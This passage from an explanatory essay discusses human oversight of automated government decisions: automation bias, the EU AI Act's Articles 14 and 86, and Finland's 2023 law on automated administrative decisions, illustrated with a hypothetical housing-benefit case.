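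To address these working conditions, the EDPS recommends enough time for each review, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and authority to override it without fear of punishment. External auditors should check how often staff simply follow the system. In Spain, for example, police followed a domestic violence program's risk assessment in 95% of cases. Auditors also need to look at individual decisions to tell whether the program was usually right or the officers had stopped thinking. For important decisions, a second official could judge the case without seeing the first one's answer. Another possible check comes from airport security, where screening machines occasionally show staff a fake weapon in an X-ray image and tell them whether they caught it.

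Some evidence supports these measures. Exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias, and people sometimes do better when they record their own view before seeing the program's output. Even good conditions may not be enough. The EDPS cites a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and generally put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Careful review also takes time, and an authority that automates to save time may not want to give its officials twenty minutes per case.

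Green is more pessimistic than Laux or the EDPS. He examined 41 laws, policies and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and found little evidence to support the requirement. Twenty mainly restrict "solely" automated decisions, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a nominal reviewer. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" involvement. He argues that such policies do harm when they fail, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe and shift the blame from the leaders who adopted it to the staff who operate it.

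Green's conclusions are close to Koulu's, but his evidence fits poorly with one of her premises. Koulu fears that officials will stop using their discretion, whereas the American judges used theirs and in many cases made the results harsher and more unequal. Discretion therefore doesn't guarantee fairness, even if some decisions can't be fair without it. Koulu can answer that the law has always had to restrain discretion as well as protect it, but that makes reasons and appeals more important than the mere presence of a person.

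Green would have agencies first decide whether to use a program in the decision. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the program is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the program has passed rigorous tests, the program can handle most of the decision. In the cases between, the agency would need experiments showing that people decide better with the program than without it, and the public or an elected body would have to approve its use. Laux supports much of this demand for evidence. The two disagree mainly about what to assume until the evidence is available, and on the present record Green's assumption that oversight will probably fail is the safer one for decisions like Anna's.

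### What Article 14 requires

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, four years after Koulu's articles. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers are the companies or authorities that develop these systems or put them on the market. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

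These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems such as those that assess eligibility for public benefits, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Until then, people in Anna's position have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

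The final text answers some of Koulu's objections better than others:

| Koulu's objection | What the Act provides | How far it meets the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers overlooked the limits of human supervisors | Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | Partly: awareness does not remove the bias |
| Nobody specified what overseers need | They must have competence, training, authority and support | Largely, but without a measurable standard |
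| The people who build systems escape attention | Providers must identify oversight measures before the system goes on the market | Largely |
| The nearest operator takes the blame | Providers and user organisations have duties of their own | Partly: Article 14 concentrates on technical measures |
| Discretion moves to system designers | No rule on who should hold discretion | Not met |
| A logged click can pass for judgement | Oversight must be "effective", but there is no minimum review time | Only if courts read "effective" strictly |

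Corrêa and colleagues identify a gap between the provider's duties and those of the user organisation. The provider chooses most of the oversight measures but may know little about the office that will use the system. The user organisation knows the office but mainly carries out the provider's instructions, and the Act does not expressly require the two to work together before the system goes into use. Corrêa and colleagues also warn that the Act treats explanations of a system's output as an aid to oversight, although people sometimes take an explanation as proof that the system is competent and stop checking.

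Article 86 of the Act will give people like Anna a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions about them. This could help her find out that the program counted her back pay, but the article does not require the official to have considered that pay. National administrative law largely determines whether an official must hear her and give reasons, and Finland has written its own rules for automated decisions.

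## Automated decisions in Finnish public administration

Finnish authorities automated their decisions gradually over several decades, mostly without a law permitting it. By the time the country's legal overseers objected, between 2018 and 2021, the Tax Administration and the benefits agency Kela were already issuing decisions that no official had checked. Koulu advised the government on the reform that followed and later studied how officials and interest groups had shaped it.

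### Decades of automation without a law

Taxation was an early candidate for automation, and Jorma Kuopus's 1988 dissertation on the tax authorities was the first large Finnish study of automated administration. According to Koulu, Mäihäniemi and colleagues (2019) in *Algoritmi päätöksentekijänä* ("Algorithm as a decision-maker"), Kuopus wanted computers to handle mass decisions based on figures and people to handle decisions that needed legal judgement. Agencies later developed their systems one at a time, and the principles they followed often stayed in internal guidelines.

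Automated decisions raised a constitutional problem in Finland. Public power there must have a basis in an act of Parliament, and officials answer personally for the lawfulness of what they do. If a program refuses an application that no official has read, it is unclear who answers for the refusal. In May 2018, the EU's GDPR also began to limit fully automated decisions. Authorities then generally needed a national law to make such decisions, and Finland had only a few narrow provisions, such as one on forestry subsidies.

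*Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022) is the government bill that led to Finland's general law on automated decisions in public administration. It describes four earlier bills that tried to authorise such decisions in particular fields, including immigration, patient insurance and social security. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, found that these bills did not define precisely enough which decisions a system could make. It asked for a general inquiry and told the government to hold back further proposals for single fields.

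In November 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman held that the Tax Administration's automated procedure was unlawful because no sufficiently precise legislation supported it. In April 2021 the Chancellor of Justice, who had opened an investigation on his own initiative, found that Kela also lacked the necessary legal basis.

Individual complaints revealed more ordinary failures. The Tax Administration sent one taxpayer an automated request for information that listed only the agency's general service numbers, and then imposed a tax increase even though the taxpayer had replied. An employment office's system issued an official statement on whether a person was eligible for unemployment benefit, although the person was neither looking for work through the office nor applying for the benefit.

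### The 2019 report to the government

The government had commissioned the report by Koulu and colleagues before most of these rulings. In October 2017 it asked for a study of how authorities could use software robots and artificial intelligence in their decisions, and what legal amendments this would require. One of the five research questions was how to change the law to promote automation, which presupposed that automation should grow.

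Koulu led the work, which the Prime Minister's Office published in June 2019. The team analysed Finnish law and compared ten other countries and the EU. It also held four workshops in 2018, with Kela, the Finnish Immigration Service and a Ministry of Justice digitalisation project, and interviewed ten experts for one to three hours each. The team did not record the interviews and used them only as background, so the report is stronger on the law than on what agencies did.

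One observation from the workshops was that agencies treated automated systems mainly as internal tools for organising work. Participants said that the projects they knew had involved little discussion of legality or good administration, a constitutional guarantee that includes the right to be heard and to receive reasons for decisions. Staff settled such questions one by one, as technical problems came up.

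Each agency had therefore begun to develop its own practices. Some approved applications automatically but left refusals to an official, while others automated only renewals. Another idea was to treat software developers as the officials who prepare a case for decision. This goes well beyond the traditional legal role, and an agency could adopt it without anyone outside noticing.

The report found no general legal bar to automation, but rejected efficiency as a sufficient reason for it. Koulu and colleagues compared four ways forward:

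- leave things as they were
- add minimum provisions to the laws on particular fields
- put common rules in a general law, such as the Administrative Procedure Act, and supplement them where necessary
- write a separate act on algorithmic decisions

They recommended common rules with supplements, to make agencies consistent while leaving room for differences between, say, taxation and child welfare. Their other main recommendation was an impact assessment for each system before and during its use, possibly with a new outside body as auditor.

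They also advised authorities to begin with rule-based systems, in which people define the path to each decision in advance, rather than learning systems, which derive patterns from data. In principle, an official can trace the steps of a rule-based decision, though the team warned that a large set of rules can become as hard to follow as a learning system.

The government's bill lists the report among its background studies, and the final legislation follows the recommended model fairly closely. This is weak evidence that the report influenced the legislation, because the Constitutional Law Committee was already pressing for a general law and its demands carried far more weight than a research report.

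### Advice on the draft rules

Koulu tried to influence the reform more directly in August 2020, when the Ministry of Justice invited comments on its plans. She and Ida Koivisto, also a legal scholar at Helsinki, replied in a joint statement (Koulu and Koivisto 2020). They supported a general law but doubted two of the distinctions the ministry wanted to base it on.

The ministry proposed to limit automation to cases without discretion. Koulu and Koivisto accepted this as a starting point, but asked how anyone could identify such cases without first examining them. Discretion often depends on an open-ended phrase in a statute, and a case that looks routine may contain an unusual fact. Translating the statute into computer instructions also involves interpreting it, and the system then applies that interpretation to everyone.

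Koulu and Koivisto objected more strongly to allowing rule-based systems while excluding ones that learn from data. Many systems combine the two, and in the 1980s rule-based programs were called artificial intelligence. They asked, for example, whether an authority could use data mining to find a rule if a person approved the rule before it was used. They expected a law tied to a particular technology to become outdated quickly.

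This criticism is in slight tension with Koulu's advice a year earlier to begin with rule-based systems. The positions are compatible, since the report recommended what to do first in practice and the ministry was drafting a legal boundary. But the report's reason for starting with rules was that people can trace them, which is also a good reason for the boundary.

An earlier immigration bill had made the agency's director general liable for automated decisions. The Constitutional Law Committee called this artificial, and Koulu and Koivisto agreed. They wanted responsibility placed as close as possible to the people who run or supervise a system, provided those people could really affect its decisions and did not just rubber-stamp them.

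### What the rules allow and forbid

The two main acts took effect on 1 May 2023. *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023) added a chapter on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act. *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023) sets out how authorities must introduce and supervise the systems. Agencies that already used automation had 18 months to adapt, until autumn 2024.

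The rules apply when a system closes a case and no person checks and approves the outcome. The system must follow processing rules that a person wrote beforehand. According to the Administration Committee's *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 39/2022 vp*, this requirement in practice prevents learning AI from making final decisions but lets officials use it as an aid.

| Situation | May a system decide alone under the general rules? |
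|---|---|
| The case needs no individual discretion | Yes |
| An official has already assessed the discretionary parts | Yes |
| Nobody has assessed a discretionary part | No |
| A person asks the authority to review its decision | No |
| A learning system would make the final decision | No |

An automated refusal is lawful only if the person can ask the authority for a free review of the whole decision. This review need not be available when the system grants what someone asked for and nobody else is affected. The law therefore allows automated refusals, which some agencies had left entirely to officials. In 2022 the government also proposed exceptions for the Tax Administration, including automated handling of some requests for review.

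An authority must state in an automated decision that a system made it and where to find the authority's deployment decision, a public document that explains the legal grounds for using the system. Unlike an ordinary decision, an automated one doesn't have to name a person who can answer questions about it.

The authority must document how its rules prevent discrimination, establish the facts and produce reasons. It must be able to show, for at least five years, which rules it used to decide a particular case and where a person took part. It must also name the people responsible for testing and monitoring the system, and correct without delay any error that could affect decisions.

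These duties address several of Koulu and Koivisto's concerns. Named people are responsible for specific tasks, and an authority must make a new deployment decision when a change to the system could affect whether the authority may use it. But the legislators kept the boundary between rule-based and learning systems, and the acts did not create the outside auditor that the 2019 report had suggested, so each authority mostly judges its own system.

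Under this definition, the new chapter doesn't apply if an official checks and approves every decision, so an authority might avoid its duties by adding the kind of hurried approval that Koulu had warned about in 2020.

### Citizens as quality controllers

In *Imaginaries of better administration*, Esko and Koulu (2023) examined what the people who helped draft the reform expected from automation. In the social study of technology, an imaginary is a shared picture of a desirable future that influences what people build and regulate. Esko and Koulu studied "law in the making", treating the reform's documents as evidence of these imaginaries.

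They studied all the statements submitted during the drafting of the general legislation, according to the University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens*. Two of the consultation rounds drew 65 and 70 statements, by the government's count. The ministries also held small hearings for government bodies, municipalities and private organisations with public duties. Koulu and Koivisto had submitted a statement in the 2020 round, so Koulu was studying a debate in which she had taken a side.

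Esko and Koulu found four visions of administration: understandable, self-monitoring, adaptive and responsible. All four describe qualities of the authorities, and the perspective of ordinary citizens was largely missing. The university's article concludes that digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers.

The Administration Committee's list of experts similarly includes many ministries, agencies, insurers and professors. A taxpayers' association and a child welfare organisation took part, but no group representing people who live on benefits did.

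The case of Anna, the housing benefit applicant with the back pay, illustrates what quality control by citizens involves. Suppose that no official is involved this time and that the income limit is €1,500 a month, averaged over three months. Anna earns €1,200 a month, but her back pay of €1,500 raises the average to €1,700, so the program refuses her application.

The letter tells Anna that a system made the decision and gives the average. She has to notice that €1,700 is more than she normally earns, work out that back pay explains the difference, and suspect that the authority should have treated the back pay separately. She then has to request a review before the deadline, and no official has to look at her case until she does.

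An official should arguably have decided Anna's case, because unusual income calls for individual judgement. But the program can pass such a case to an official only if the people who wrote its rules thought of back pay. If they didn't, Anna's complaint may be the first sign of the gap in the rules. Other applicants with back pay who accept their refusals will remain without the benefit unless the authority looks for them.

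People have always had to complain about official mistakes, and the law also obliges authorities to monitor their systems. But an official might have asked about the extra €1,500 before refusing Anna's application, whereas now she has to find the problem herself after the refusal. This is hardest for people who are ill, read Finnish poorly or don't know the rules, and they are often the ones who depend on benefits. The study of consultation statements can't show how many people this affects, but it explains why so few of the people involved in the drafting raised the question.

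### Speed, consistency and savings

The agencies had good reasons to automate. In the 2018 workshops, they expected automation to shorten processing times, make better use of staff and improve customer service. Finland's national AI strategy also cites the ageing population, which leaves fewer workers to serve more people. Getting a correct decision sooner helps applicants who are waiting for rent money. If programs handle the simple applications, officials may also have more time for cases like Anna's. But these benefits were expected, not measured, and an agency could instead use the time it saves to cut staff.

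The public seems open to automation. In a survey of 1,031 Finns, conducted in the same research programme as the 2019 report, people were most positive about automating routine tasks. Clear instructions and limits would make 81% of respondents more favourable to wider use of AI by authorities, which suggests that the new legislation also serves the agencies' interests.

Koulu and Koivisto acknowledge that automation can make decisions more predictable and remove human errors. Two officials might treat Anna's back pay differently, while a program treats everyone's the same way. But if the program's rule is wrong, it repeats the mistake in every similar case. Officials' mistakes are scattered and hard to trace, whereas an authority that knows which rule was wrong can use its records to find every decision the rule affected. Koulu and Koivisto argue that the authority should then correct all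 of them on its own initiative. The 2023 rules on automated systems require the authority to repair the procedure, but leave the correction of past decisions to other legislation.
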